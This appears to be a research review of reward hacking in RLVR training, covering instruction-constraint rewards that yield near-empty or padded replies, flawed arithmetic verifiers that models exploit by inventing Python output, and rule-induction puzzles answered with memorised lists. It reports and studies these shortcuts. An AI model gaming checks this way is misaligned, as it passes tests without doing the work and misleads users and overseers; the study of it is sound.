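The choice of training prompts may also have raised the hack rate. Guo and colleagues had a larger model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, answer each candidate prompt eight times, and kept the prompt only if between one and four answers passed. They did this because very easy or impossible prompts teach the model little. The 7-billion-parameter model probably passed less often than the larger one. GRPO rewards an empty reply most when few others in its group pass, so shortcuts spread more easily when the training prompts are difficult. Nobody has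 measured how selecting prompts this way affects the hack rate when the reward comes from programs alone.

### The same training on five models

Yoon and colleagues compared the effects across more models, with five starting points. Four were Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B, each trained with and without *thinking mode*, in which the model writes out its reasoning before it answers. The fifth was the same DPO version of Tülu 3 8B that Pyatkin and colleagues had used. They trained on the prompts released with IFBench, which have one to five constraints each. After training, each model answered the IFBench prompts three times, and GPT-5.6 Sol rated the responses.

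Average constraint satisfaction rose from 26.98% to 44.93%, while average response quality fell from 4.51 to 2.96. Quality fell in all five cases.

This confirmation of the earlier result is only partly independent, because the two groups shared training data and one starting model. But they used different training software and different judges, so a quirk in either is unlikely to explain the agreement.

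The most complete figures are for Qwen3-1.7B without thinking mode. Its constraint satisfaction rose from 22.2% to 41.4%, while its quality rating fell from 3.98 to 2.16 and its responses shrank to less than a third of their former length. Yoon and colleagues also calculated the probability of each response under the frozen, untrained model, given only the request. The average log-probability per token fell from −1.50 to −5.91, which means the probability of a typical token fell from about 22% to about 0.3%. Some of that drop must come from the constraints themselves, since odd rules produce odd text, but a drop this large is also consistent with replies that have little to do with the request.

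One example shows how the shortening works. The user asked for an explanation of relativistic speed with an emoji at the end of every sentence. Before training, Qwen3-1.7B wrote eleven sentences covering time dilation, length contraction and the speed of light as a limit, and the response scored 5. After training, it wrote two sentences and scored 2. The first said that relativistic speed means moving at close to the speed of light, and the second said that every sentence ends with an emoji. A response of two sentences has far fewer places to leave out an emoji than one of eleven.

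Quality fell most for constraints on individual words. The untrained models also did worst on these constraints, and training raised satisfaction of them most. This fits the idea that shortcuts spread mainly where the model can't yet meet a constraint with a proper answer. But it isn't proof, because word-level constraints may also do the most damage to any answer that obeys them.

### Is the loss just the price of obeying the rules?

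Constraints may lower quality regardless of how a model is trained. A recipe that never repeats a word will be bad even if a gifted writer produces it, so a model that starts obeying such rules will get lower ratings without having taken any shortcut. IFBench's annotators removed incompatible pairs of requests and constraints, but a compatible constraint can still make the answer worse.

To test this, Yoon and colleagues sorted the prompts by whether the response passed before and after training, and compared quality within each group.

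| Before training | After training | Average change in quality |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | Pass | −1.26 |
| Fail | Pass | −2.05 |

When a response passed only after training, some of the drop in quality may have come from meeting the constraint. But when the responses from before and after training both passed, the model already had an acceptable answer that met the constraint, and training replaced it with a worse one. "Config" is an extreme case. Quality fell by an average of 1.26 in this group, nearly as much as the overall fall of 1.55, so meeting the constraint can't be the whole explanation.

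The 0.79-point difference between the two figures can't be attributed to the constraints alone, because the groups contain different prompts. The prompts that the model failed at first are presumably harder, and harder constraints also give shortcuts more of an advantage. The difference therefore probably combines the loss from meeting the constraints with the loss from taking shortcuts. There is some evidence that the loss from meeting the constraints can be small. In the same paper, a model trained with an extra reward for answering the request lost only 0.28 points on newly passing responses, though it had fewer of them.

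A judge model that isn't shown a constraint may mark down a response for strange bullets or vocabulary that the user requested. Pyatkin and colleagues deliberately hid the constraint from GPT-4.1, so this may have lowered its ratings. The problem doesn't apply to their AlpacaEval result, because those requests had no such constraints.

The case of Yoon and colleagues is less clear. They define quality as how well a response answers the request alone. But, following Pyatkin and colleagues, they also instruct the judge to consider how well the response "conforms to the constraints". The judge may therefore have been grading compliance with constraints it wasn't shown.

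If GPT-5.6 Sol was shown the constraints, it should have given the trained models credit for meeting more of them, and the ratings understate how much the answers themselves deteriorated. If it wasn't, the ratings may overstate the decline. This uncertainty matters much less when both responses met the constraint, and quality still fell by 1.26 points in those cases. The judge also doesn't seem to lower its ratings much for odd formatting. When the model trained with the extra reward defined preludes, caprichos, romances and ballads properly behind "!?!?" bullets, its list got a 6, one point more than the untrained model's answer without such bullets.

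### Do the judges simply prefer longer answers?

Constraint training shortens responses, so a judge biased toward length would give lower quality scores even if the shorter responses were just as good. Yoon and colleagues' judge may have been biased this way, because its instructions list depth and "sufficient detail" among the criteria.

Two results suggest that this isn't the main explanation. When Yoon and colleagues rewarded likelihood directly, the model gave repetitive responses averaging 1,677 tokens, and the judge rated them slightly lower than the much shorter responses from constraint-only training, so length alone doesn't earn a good rating. Guo and colleagues measured the hack rate with a program that looks for known shortcuts, not with ratings.

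More evidence comes from three benchmarks that use rubrics, which are lists of specific criteria for each prompt. Here the criteria include the constraints, so the grader receives them.

AdvancedIF uses expert-written criteria for requests with several requirements. Yoon and colleagues report two scores for it: the share of responses that meet every criterion and the share of all criteria met. FollowBench adds constraints one at a time over five levels of difficulty, and its three scores measure how many constraints a model satisfies and how far up the levels it gets without a failure. ComplexBench combines constraints through conditions and sequences. It scores word usage, meaning, format, and *utility* separately, where utility covers whether the answer is useful and factually correct.

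That makes nine scores for each of five models, or 45 comparisons. Constraint-only training beat the starting model in 14 of them:

| Benchmark | Comparisons | Trained model scored higher |
|---|---|---|
| AdvancedIF | 10 | 4 |
| FollowBench | 15 | 6 |
| ComplexBench: format | 5 | 4 |
| ComplexBench: word usage, meaning and utility | 15 | 0 |

The models nearly always improved on format, the score closest to what the training rewarded. None of the five models improved on word usage, meaning or utility. The word-usage result is a little surprising, because the training included keyword rules. The models may have learned to insert words without learning to use them where they belong, but this is a guess.

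A count of wins and losses treats tiny differences like large ones. Some of the 14 improvements are smaller than the variation between repeated evaluations, and so are some of the losses. The sizes of the changes in utility are more informative:

| Starting model | Utility before | Utility after | Scores improved, out of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 51.1 | 40.9 | 0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, thinking | 54.9 | 50.9 | 3 |
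| Qwen3-4B | 60.3 | 52.6 | 3 |
| Qwen3-4B, thinking | 63.3 | 62.6 | 6 |
| Tülu 3 8B (DPO) | 58.9 | 50.0 | 2 |

The three models without thinking mode lost between 7.7 and 10.2 points, which is a large drop on questions about whether the answer was useful and correct. A rubric doesn't completely remove the effect of length, since a longer answer has more chances to meet a criterion about content. But that advantage is legitimate, because a response that leaves out half of what the user wanted should score lower than one that includes it, and padding adds no points for a criterion the response has already met.

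### Would larger models do the same?

The models in these experiments are all small. The largest known to have been trained on constraint checks alone has 8 billion parameters. Guo and colleagues also trained a 32-billion-parameter model, but its reported results come from the full reward, which includes the check on what the user wanted.

Constraint-only training may do less damage to more capable models, judging by the utility scores. Before training, Qwen3-4B in thinking mode had the best scores of the five on all nine measures. After constraint-only training, it improved on everything in AdvancedIF and FollowBench and lost less than a point of utility. This may be because a model that can plan before it writes more often finds an answer that is both substantive and compliant, so GRPO has something better than an empty reply to reinforce.

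However, this is only one model, and it made three passes through the training data while the others made four. Its IFBench quality rating also fell, as did those of the other models. Larger size alone doesn't seem to have prevented utility loss in this range, since Tülu 3 8B was the largest of the five models and lost 8.9 points. Thinking mode may matter more, since both Qwen3 models lost less utility with it than without it.

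The problem may not disappear with scale. As a model improves, the constraints it always meets stop contributing to GRPO's updates, and the training signal comes from those it still sometimes fails. Developers who want further progress will add harder constraints. Training could then give a very capable model the same incentive it gave Qwen3-1.7B, but on harder prompts.

None of these experiments settles the matter. Doing so would require training a much larger model on constraints alone and comparing it with its earlier version. Released models can't fully substitute for this. Yoon and colleagues found lower quality after RLVR in the OLMo 3 family, but its developers trained those models on other tasks at the same time. Having people rate some of the responses would also help, since all the quality ratings in the before-and-after comparisons come from language models.

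## What released models show

Training on constraint checks alone made small models worse at answering, but developers who plan to release a model also train it on maths, code and conversation. Released models can show whether high constraint scores and poor answers go together. They are weaker evidence about the cause, because they differ in many other ways.

### OLMo 3 before and after RLVR

The best comparison comes from OLMo 3, a family of fully open models from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), the nonprofit that also created IFBench. Ai2 released copies of the models from several stages of training, including just before and after RLVR. Yoon and colleagues compared three of these before-and-after pairs on IFBench. In all three, the later version met more constraints but answered the requests less well. The earlier version also assigned a lower probability to the later version's responses,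 given the request alone.

Ai2's technical report, *Olmo 3* (2025), gives benchmark scores for four such pairs. The Think models, unlike the Instruct models, reason at length before answering. AlpacaEval 2 tests how well models answer ordinary requests without attached constraints, and the version used here corrects for judges' preference for longer answers.

| Model | IFBench before | IFBench after | AlpacaEval 2 before | AlpacaEval 2 after |
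|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B Think | 28.3 | 41.6 | 50.6 | 52.1 |
| 32B Think | 34.4 | 47.6 | 78.6 | 74.2 |
| 7B Instruct | 29.3 | 32.3 | 43.3 | 40.9 |
| 32B Instruct (version 3.1) | 36.3 | 39.7 | 69.7 | 59.8 |

IFBench scores rose in all four pairs, and AlpacaEval scores fell in three. The exception, a 1.5-point AlpacaEval rise for 7B Think, may be noise, since scores had a standard deviation of about 1.2 points when the developers repeated the test. The 9.9-point fall for 32B Instruct is far too large to be noise.

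These figures don't fit well with the constraint reward being the main cause of the AlpacaEval losses. If it were, the models that improved most on constraints should have lost most on AlpacaEval. But 7B Think gained 13.3 points on IFBench and lost nothing on AlpacaEval, while 32B Instruct gained only 3.4 and lost the most. 32B Instruct mostly learned maths during this stage. Its score on the 2024 AIME, an American maths competition, rose from 35.2 to 67.8. Maths problems made up 37% of the Instruct models' prompts for this stage, and constraint prompts made up 22%.

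The training stage before RLVR may also have inflated the scores that RLVR started from. That stage trained the Instruct models partly on pairs of responses that a GPT model had ranked, and 32B Instruct's AlpacaEval score rose from 42.2 to 69.7. Some of that gain may have come from a style that language-model judges score highly, and further training of any kind could make that style weaker. This would affect Yoon and colleagues' quality ratings too.

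A longer run of the same training is more informative. Ai2 stopped the first 32B Think model after 750 steps of reinforcement learning, then continued the run to 2,300 steps and released the result as OLMo 3.1 Think. IFBench rose further, from 47.6 to 68.1, while AlpacaEval fell further, from 74.2 to 69.1. The model had also scored 69.1 on AlpacaEval before DPO, so reinforcement learning had cancelled all of DPO's gain on that test. Ai2 describes most other benchmarks as largely unchanged, apart from gains in maths, reasoning and instruction following. The starting model and data were the same and only the amount of training differed, so more training on this mixture probably caused the drop in AlpacaEval, but the comparison doesn't show which part of the mixture was responsible.

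### How OLMo 3 rewarded instruction following

OLMo 3's constraint prompts came from the IF-RLVR data and had up to five constraints each. A response earned 1 if it met every constraint and 0 otherwise. This reward is stricter than the averaged reward that Yoon and colleagues used, and it can favour empty replies more strongly.

Suppose that a proper answer has an 80% chance of meeting each of five constraints and a nearly empty one has a 95% chance, independently each time. With averaging, they earn 0.80 and 0.95 on average. With the all-or-nothing rule, they earn 0.33 and 0.77, so the empty reply's lead triples from 0.15 to about 0.45. (The numbers are invented, and an all-or-nothing rule has an obvious justification, since a user who sets five conditions presumably wants all five.)

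The developers also dropped the KL penalty and write that this did not lead to over-optimization. They also stopped dividing advantages by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which works in the opposite direction because it reduces the extra weight that ordinary GRPO gives to a lone passing response on a hard prompt.

General chat prompts made up about 20% of the Think models' prompts and 29% of the Instruct models'. A language model, Qwen3 32B, scored the quality of each response to these prompts between 0 and 1, in some cases by comparing it with a reference answer. It didn't score responses to constraint prompts, so an answer of "config" got full marks if it met all the constraints.

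The developers had reason to think this mixture would be enough. When they trained an early version of 7B Think on constraint prompts alone, AlpacaEval scores fell as IFEval scores rose. The full mixture reached a similar IFEval score while keeping AlpacaEval high, which they credit to the judge. The judge may have helped, but the mixture also added maths and code and reduced the share of constraint prompts, and any of these changes could have contributed.

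AlpacaEval's requests also look like the chat prompts that the judge scored, and a model could learn to answer those well while taking shortcuts whenever it sees a constraint. A steady AlpacaEval score is therefore compatible with the lower quality that Yoon and colleagues found on IFBench, where every request has a constraint.

### Frontier models with and without the constraint

Yoon and colleagues also ran IFBench on frontier models. They measured response quality by averaging ratings from three judges (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) of how well each response answered the request. Models that satisfied more of the constraints tended to have lower response quality. The researchers link this combination to reinforcement learning for instruction following, citing the technical reports for NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra and for DeepSeek V4.

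Yoon and colleagues checked whether the high scorers were simply worse at answering questions. They gave models the same requests without the constraints, and all the models in this comparison got high ratings. Adding the constraints lowered the ratings, most of all for the models that satisfied constraints most often.

For example, DeepSeek V4 Pro replied "No. 0 1 2 3 4" to a request that came with the five-number constraint. That reply got an average rating of 2.00, against 9.33 for the explanation it wrote without the constraint. The judges give whole numbers, so three ratings that average 9.33 must all be at least 8, and three that average 2.00 must all be at most 4. The contrast therefore doesn't depend on one judge's taste.

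It also doesn't depend on the constraint being difficult. An explanation has plenty of room for five numbers. The model could have written it as five numbered points, or written it without figures and added a sentence containing five. Either might be slightly awkward, but wouldn't lose seven points. So the model could have given a good answer that passed the check, but it didn't. This is only one reply, though, and Yoon and colleagues chose it as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often the model does this.

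### What the comparison leaves open

Because each comparison tests the same model on the same request, with and without the constraint, neither the difficulty of the request nor gaps in the model's knowledge can explain the drop. A judge's preference for a particular model's style should also mostly cancel out, because it would raise both ratings.

Comparing how far each model's quality rating drops doesn't cancel out the effect of the constraint itself. Suppose that obeying a constraint lowers any answer's rating by 2 points, that no model takes shortcuts, and that every model gets a 9 on the plain requests. A model that ignores a constraint can give its usual answer and still get a 9, so a model that obeys 80% of the time will average 7.4 and one that obeys 40% of the time will average 8.2. The more obedient model has the higher constraint score, the lower quality rating and the larger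 drop. The frontier comparison shows the same pattern, which arises in this example without any reward hacking.

How much of the real pattern this explains depends on how much the constraints themselves lower the quality of an answer. The drop is probably close to zero when the constraint is to include five numbers, and large for a summary in which each word must start with the next letter of the alphabet. Checking IFBench's prompts by hand guarantees only that some acceptable answer exists, not that it would rate a 9.

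Comparing models only on prompts where both passed could separate the two explanations. In the controlled training runs, quality fell even when the responses from before and after training both met the constraints, so the difficulty of meeting them can't easily explain the drop. Yoon and colleagues don't report this comparison for the frontier models. Another test would be to have good writers produce the best compliant answers they can and have the same judges rate them. Those ratings would give a ceiling for each prompt, and a model's shortfall from it would be a much better sign of shortcuts than its shortfall from an unconstrained answer.

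Even a clear shortfall wouldn't show that a constraint reward caused it. Frontier models differ in size, data and reasoning as well as in their rewards, and models from the same developer tend to share these things. In May 2026, Ai2 (2026) reported that IFBench scores clustered sharply by model family:

| Developer | Models | IFBench score |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | Grok 4.20, Grok 4.3 | 82.9%, 81.3% |
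| Google | Gemini 3 Flash, 3.1 Flash-Lite, 3.1 Pro (all previews) | 78.0%, 77.2%, 77.1% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 | 75.9%, 73.9% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7, Sonnet 4.6, 4.5 Haiku | 54.3% to 58.6% |

Google's Flash-Lite model scored as well as its Pro model, and Claude Opus 4.7 scored far below Gemini 3.1 Pro although the two tied on a broad index of capability. The scores therefore seem to depend a lot on how each developer trains its models. This fits Yoon and colleagues' suspicion about training, but it also weakens the correlation as evidence, because if the developer matters most, twenty models from five developers are closer to five independent observations than to twenty.

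### An earlier sign in Qwen2.5

In 2025, Pyatkin and colleagues compared whether IFBench responses from four existing models (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a Gemini model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and Tülu 3 70B) met the constraint with how highly a judge rated them as answers to the request. Constraint accuracy and judge scores agreed best for Tülu 3 70B. The correlation was most negative for Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, and the researchers concluded that the model tends to prioritize the constraint over the request.

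This is a correlation across one model's responses, whereas the 2026 comparison is across models. It avoids the problem of comparing different developers, but it can still be negative simply because obeying a constraint makes an answer worse, even if the model keeps that loss of quality as small as possible. The contrast with Tülu 3 70B is more interesting because both models were given the same prompts. Still, they may have satisfied the constraints on different prompts, and some constraints reduce quality much more than others.

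### Who relies on constraint scores

Artificial Analysis added IFBench to its Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks into one widely quoted number, in August 2025. Declan Jackson of Artificial Analysis told Ai2 that developers cared a lot about instruction following and that the company wanted to test it explicitly. Jackson also said that most benchmarks in the Index stop being useful within about six months because models score near the top, but that this hadn't happened to IFBench.

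Artificial Analysis removed IFBench from the Index in June 2026, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. The version notes describe a shift in weight towards agentic tasks, in which a model works through many steps with tools. The removal wasn't a response to Yoon and colleagues' paper, which came out in October. None of the nine evaluations in the November 2026 Index is dedicated to testing output constraints.

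Artificial Analysis still runs IFBench on new models and publishes the scores separately. It asks each of 294 questions five times and applies the loose, whole-prompt rule, but does not rate the answers. DeepSeek V4 Pro's five numbers would count as a full success. Anyone who chooses a model by this score learns how often it follows instructions, but not how good its answers are when it does.

Artificial Analysis already combines pass/fail checks with head-to-head comparisons of analysis and presentation in AA-Briefcase, a test of long business projects that makes up 15% of the Index. Language models do this grading, so it lacks the low cost and repeatability that made IFBench attractive. The extra cost would be small, though, for a benchmark of 294 short answers.

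Yoon and colleagues note that several developers' technical reports also use only IFBench's constraint scores to describe instruction following. *Olmo 3* does better by listing AlpacaEval in the same table and mentioning the 5-point drop. But the two scores come from different prompts, so they don't show the quality of the answers that pass the constraint checks.

Among models whose reports disclose their rewards, training has moved away from rewarding constraints alone. Tülu 3 used only a program to score its constraint prompts. OLMo 3 did the same but added a judge on separate chat prompts, even though Pyatkin and colleagues had already suggested adding a quality signal to the constraint prompts themselves. *AdvancedIF* (2025) describes training Llama 4 Maverick, a large open-weight model from Meta, with a second copy of the model fine-tuned to grade each response against a rubric. A rubric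 can cover what the user asked for as well as the format, so in principle a bare list of numbers would fail. The researchers also tested a change to the reward meant to reduce reward hacking, rather than assuming that the rubric would solve the problem.

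## Experiments in which the true reward can be computed

Language models supplied most of the quality ratings in the experiments so far, and their biases may have distorted those ratings. Some researchers avoid this problem by choosing tasks narrow enough for a program to score the whole task. They train a model only on a partial check, use a second program to compute the true score of every response, and compare the two scores.

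A model's reward rises whether it gets better at the task or at passing the check without doing the task, so the true score has to come from outside the training run. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) proves that even the complete record of a run gives no advantage in detecting bad responses that the verifier accepted.

### Explaining access-control decisions

Arunkumar and colleagues ran the most detailed experiment of this kind, using software that allows or blocks actions such as sending an email. Each request has ten features, including the user's role, whether the user has logged in, where the data is going and whether it contains credentials. The software checks the request against a list of rules in order and applies the first one that matches. Only 124,416 different requests are possible, so a computer can check them all.

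The model receives a request, the rules and the decision, and writes two to four sentences explaining the decision. A program then identifies which features the explanation cites.

Suppose a rule blocks users who haven't logged in from sending credentials to a public website, and no other rule applies. When a request breaks this rule, those three features settle the decision, whatever the other seven are. They form a *minimal sufficient reason*, because no smaller part of the set would settle it. Some requests have several such reasons. The true score combines two quantities:

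```
precision  = cited features that belong to any minimal reason / all cited features
recall     = cited features of the best-covered minimal reason / size of that reason
true score = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)
```

(Explanations also lose points for being too long or stating the wrong decision.) An explanation that cites exactly the three features scores 1. One that also cites five irrelevant features has a precision of 3/8 and a recall of 1, so it scores 0.55.

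This score is exact, but it depends only on which features the explanation mentions, so a muddled sentence that mentions the right three would also score 1.

### Selection error

Three of the verifiers that Arunkumar and colleagues tested are partial in the sense used here:

- The *decision-only* verifier checks whether the explanation states the right decision.
- The *sufficiency* verifier measures how far the cited features settle the decision.
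- The *recall-only* verifier uses the recall formula above and ignores precision.

Before training anything, the researchers measured how well each verifier ranks explanations. They took pairs of explanations with different true scores and calculated the share of pairs in which the verifier scored the worse explanation higher, counting ties as half. They call this share the *selection error*. It is 0 for a verifier that always ranks correctly and 0.5 for one that ranks at random.

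Here are four invented explanations of the blocked request:

| Explanation | Features cited | True score | Decision-only | Recall-only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precise | The three that matter | 1.00 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Incomplete | Two of the three | 0.80 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Padded | The three plus five others | 0.55 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Bare | None | 0.00 | 1 | 0.00 |

The four explanations make six pairs, and a tie counts as half an error. The decision-only verifier ties all six pairs, so its selection error is 3/6, or 0.5. The recall-only verifier ranks four pairs correctly, ties the precise and padded explanations, and ranks the padded one above the incomplete one. Its selection error is (0.5 + 1)/6, or 0.25.

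In the real test, with explanations built from templates for 60 requests, the selection error was 0.504 for decision-only, 0.208 for sufficiency and 0.132 for recall-only.

### Training on the three partial verifiers

Arunkumar and colleagues then trained Qwen3-4B, which had already learned the task from examples, for 150 steps on each verifier. At each step, the model wrote eight explanations, and their rewards were compared within the group, as in GRPO. The researchers tested the model on 96 requests governed by rule lists that it had not trained on, where its true score started at 0.731.

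| Training reward | Final score on that reward | Final true score | Steps with no learning signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact score, two runs | Same as true score | 0.838 and 0.905 | 11 and 24 |
| Decision-only | 1.000 | 0.714 | 137 |
| Sufficiency | 0.940 | 0.667 | 68 |
| Recall-only | 0.974 | 0.692 | 75 |

The model learned almost nothing from the decision-only reward. The prompt already contains the decision, so repeating it is easy, and in 137 of the 150 steps all eight explanations received the same reward. The fall from 0.731 to 0.714 is smaller than the measurement error, so this run doesn't show that the reward made explanations worse. But the model missed the improvement that came from training on the exact score, which averaged 0.14.

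Rewarding sufficiency made explanations worse, and a second run ended even lower, at 0.639. The model had learned to pad its explanations by citing nearly every feature, which pins down nearly the whole request and so trivially settles the decision. Padding also satisfies the recall-only verifier, because an explanation that cites every feature must include every minimal reason. Under that verifier, the score fell to 0.692. The drop from the starting score is less certain in this case, but 0.692 is far below the score achieved with the exact reward.

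In one padded explanation about an intern's blocked email, the model cited eight factors: the intern's role, the lack of authentication, the read-only scope, the email tool, personal data, credentials, the public destination and earlier violations. A human reader might well have found the explanation thorough, but five of the eight factors were irrelevant. The explanation received 1.00 from the sufficiency verifier, while its true score was 0.55.

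The padding also didn't make the explanations longer. In the first sufficiency run, the average number of cited features rose from 6.0 to 7.5 while the average length fell from 65 words to 57, so monitoring length would not have revealed the problem. In "config", the model instead left out the content altogether, but in both cases it changed something that the reward didn't measure.

### Imperfect verifiers that did no harm

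Some verifiers with obvious flaws trained the model about as well as the exact score did. One used an outdated copy of the rules that was missing a rule, and its two runs ended at true scores of 0.875 and 0.840. It scored most explanations far too low, but GRPO compares responses within a group, so lowering all their scores by a similar amount changes little. Another did not distinguish between certain related features, such as different kinds of sensitive data. Its runs ended at 0.844 and 0.806, the second slightly lower than the researchers had predicted.

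A verifier that used a language model to identify the cited features also did no measurable harm, ending at 0.865. But this was a single run, and the language model only had to extract features for a fixed formula, so the result provides little evidence about judges that rate an answer's overall quality.

Random misreading was harmful. One verifier had a 15% chance of misrecording whether each feature was cited, so it got at least one feature wrong in about 80% of explanations. Its runs ended at 0.678 and 0.648, about as low as the sufficiency runs, but without the padding.

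### What failed to replicate

Arunkumar and colleagues tried to predict the damage, meaning how far a run's final true score falls below that of a run trained on the exact score. Their formula is

```
damage ≈ β · (selection error) · (share of steps with a learning signal)
```

In the first set of runs, β was 1.81 for verifiers that scored explanations too high on average and 0.77 for those that scored them too low. The first sufficiency run had a selection error of 0.209 on training requests, so the formula gives 1.81 × 0.209 × 0.547, or about 0.21, close to the measured 0.204. The match isn't an independent test, because the researchers had fitted the formula to these runs.

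The formula did badly on new cases. When the researchers rebuilt the training in different software, the formula predicted sufficiency damage of 0.311, but the measured damage was 0.084. Across ten comparisons with two base models, sufficiency damage ranged from 0.017 to 0.096, against an original average of 0.218. Seven of the ten results were more than two standard errors above zero. The researchers tested several technical explanations for the smaller damage, and none accounted for it.

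The recall-only verifier again caused padding, with damage of 0.122. The verifiers with the missing rule and the merged features again did almost no damage. So whether a verifier causes padding seems fairly predictable from its design, but the amount of damage does not.

Results on real rules were less clear. The researchers adapted 14 public access-control policies, but the reasons for most decisions involved only one or two features, and the untrained model already scored 0.759. Even the exact reward gave no learning signal in 85 of 150 steps, and the damage from each partial verifier was indistinguishable from zero.

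They also tested the model that had learned to pad on five of the real policies. It still cited nearly everything, but its average true score of 0.779 was the highest of any model they compared. The differences were within the margin of error. The formula apparently penalizes padding less when most of a policy's few features are relevant, so a true reward that can be computed exactly may still not capture everything a reader would want.

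### Listing cases instead of stating a rule

*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) used another task, in which the model has to infer a general rule from examples. Each puzzle describes several trains and their cars, labels each train eastbound or westbound, and asks for a logical rule that explains the labels, such as "a train is eastbound if it has a red car".

Many differently worded rules can be correct, so a common check is to apply the model's rule to the examples and see whether it gives the right labels. But a list passes this check too:

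```
rule:  eastbound(T) :- has_car(T, C), car_color(C, red).
list:  eastbound(train0). eastbound(train3). eastbound(train7).
```

The first line applies to any train with a red car. The second only lists the given answers, so it can't classify a new train. Some lists were harder to spot because they were written as rules, such as "a train is eastbound if it has car0_1 or car10_1", where each name belongs to one particular car.

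Helff and colleagues detected the lists by renaming all the trains and cars, keeping their colours and other properties, and running the same answer again. A real rule still works after this change, but a list fails because its names no longer exist. They counted an answer as a shortcut if it passed the original check but failed after the renaming.

They gave models 1,000 puzzles in four tiers of difficulty. These are some of the results for the 250 puzzles in the hardest tier:

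| Model | Solved with a real rule | Shortcuts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50% | 1 |
| GPT-5 Mini, high reasoning effort | 44% | 59 |
| GPT-5 Mini, low reasoning effort | 8% | 0 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 3% | 184 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 2% | 7 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 2% | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 1% | 0 |

GPT-5 Nano took the shortcut on 74% of these puzzles. The original check would have scored it at about 77%, although the model found a real rule for only 3%.

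The eight models that Helff and colleagues classed as not trained with RLVR took no shortcuts in any tier. This suggests that RLVR is involved, but the researchers had to presume how OpenAI's models were trained, and two OLMo models that had gone through RLVR also took no shortcuts. OLMo 3.1 32B, which had a longer run of the same training as OLMo 3 32B, took 13 shortcuts in total. This fits the idea that more optimization makes shortcuts more likely, although 13 out of 1,000 is few.

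Their training experiment is better evidence about the cause. They trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model on the puzzles for about 500 steps, one rewarded by the original check and the other by the check with renamed objects. In the first run, scores on both checks rose together until about step 250. The score on the original check then kept climbing while the score with renamed objects levelled off, and the gap reached about 3.5 points out of 10. In the second run, the gap stayed close to zero.

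In the first run, training on the partial check stopped improving the true score halfway through but didn't lower it. The shortcut appeared only after the model had been improving at the real task for a while, so the problem would not have shown up in a shorter experiment.

### Planting errors in an arithmetic checker

Egashira and colleagues built verifiers with known errors for sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. The correct answer to every sum is known, so they could always compute true accuracy. Before training, Qwen3-1.7B-Base answered 20.6% correctly at the sampling settings they used in training. Afterwards its accuracy depended heavily on the planted error:

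| Error in the verifier | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|
| None | 85.6% |
| Rejects half of right answers at random | 84.1% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% |
| Accepts answers that are off by less than 10% | 69.2% |
| Accepts any response containing "Certainly" | 64.3% |
| Accepts any response containing "python" | 0.6% |

The two trigger words had different effects because of what the model wrote around them. With "Certainly", it started with the word and then did the arithmetic mostly correctly. Once nearly every response passed, there was little left to learn from, so accuracy stalled well above its starting point. With "python", the model wrote code and then made up the code's output. In one example, it gave −33.05 for the sum above, whose answer is 79.637. Training reinforced this until the model had lost nearly all its original ability.

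The researchers also made the "python" trigger work only some of the time. When it worked half the time, the model didn't exploit it, and training went almost as well as with a perfect verifier. When it worked 80% of the time, accuracy began to collapse but then partly recovered.

A likely explanation is that always writing fake code would earn about 0.5 on average in the first case and 0.8 in the second, while correct arithmetic would earn about 0.86. Gupta and Joshi attribute the result to the trigger's low conditional advantage, but that advantage is calculated from the true reward alone, so it doesn't depend on how often the trigger fires.

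This matters for partial verifiers because their errors are usually consistent. A word counter accepts "config" on every attempt, so the shortcut does not have that disadvantage.

Some verifier flaws are harder to exploit. When the verifier accepted any response within a certain range of lengths, the models mostly failed to exploit this much, and the error only slowed their learning. An instruction-tuned Qwen model never wrote "python" during training, so the flaw triggered by that word had no effect on it. Larger size did not reliably protect models, since a 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model stalled and collapsed in the same pattern as the smaller ones.

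Even very frequent wrongful rejections did less harm than "python". In one test, the verifier rejected every answer written in English. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, while OLMo learned to insert repeated English words that confused the language detector. Both then improved at arithmetic.

### Matching the final answer

Answer matching, the partial verifier in ordinary maths training, errs mostly by rejecting correct answers. Gupta and Joshi report that for rule-based maths checkers, at least 99% of accepted answers are right, but the checkers accept only 86% to 93% of right answers. In one audit of 226,000 rejected responses, 38.5% were correct. A large share of rejections can be mistakes even when a checker accepts most right answers. For example, if a model gets 80 of 100 problems right and the checker accepts 90% of the right answers, it rejects 8 right answers and the 20 wrong ones,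 so 29% of its rejections are mistakes.

Checkers do worse outside mathematics, where answers take more forms. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, they accepted fewer than 60% of correct answers on a broader set of questions.

Many of the mistakes are mundane. Xin traced 93% of the failures of one checker's default configuration to spaces and punctuation. Two configurations of the same software disagreed on about half of the answers that were mathematically identical to the reference. Wrongful acceptances were rarer but could follow an exact pattern. The checker that accepted 10,001 in place of 10,000 rejected every off-by-one answer when the reference was below 10,000 and accepted every one when it was 10,000 or more.

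Xin didn't train any models, but Gupta and Joshi cite a training study in which correcting wrongful rejections modestly raised average accuracy, from 51.8% to 54.5%.

### Right answers from bad reasoning

The reasoning in ordinary maths solutions can't be scored exactly, so the evidence here again relies on language models as judges. In *FAPO*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had Qwen3-32B look for invalid steps in solutions from three models that reached the correct final answer. It found them in 20% to 40% of these solutions. The researchers then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a reward that checked only the final answer. Accuracy rose steadily, but the share of correct-answer solutions with invalid steps stayed at around 30%.

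This can be true even though Wen and colleagues found that training on final answers improves reasoning. If accuracy rises from 20% to 60% while the share of right answers with flawed reasoning stays at 30%, responses with a right answer and sound reasoning rise from 14% of all responses to 42%. Wen and colleagues measured this kind of improvement. Right answers with flawed reasoning also rise, from 6% of all responses to 18%.

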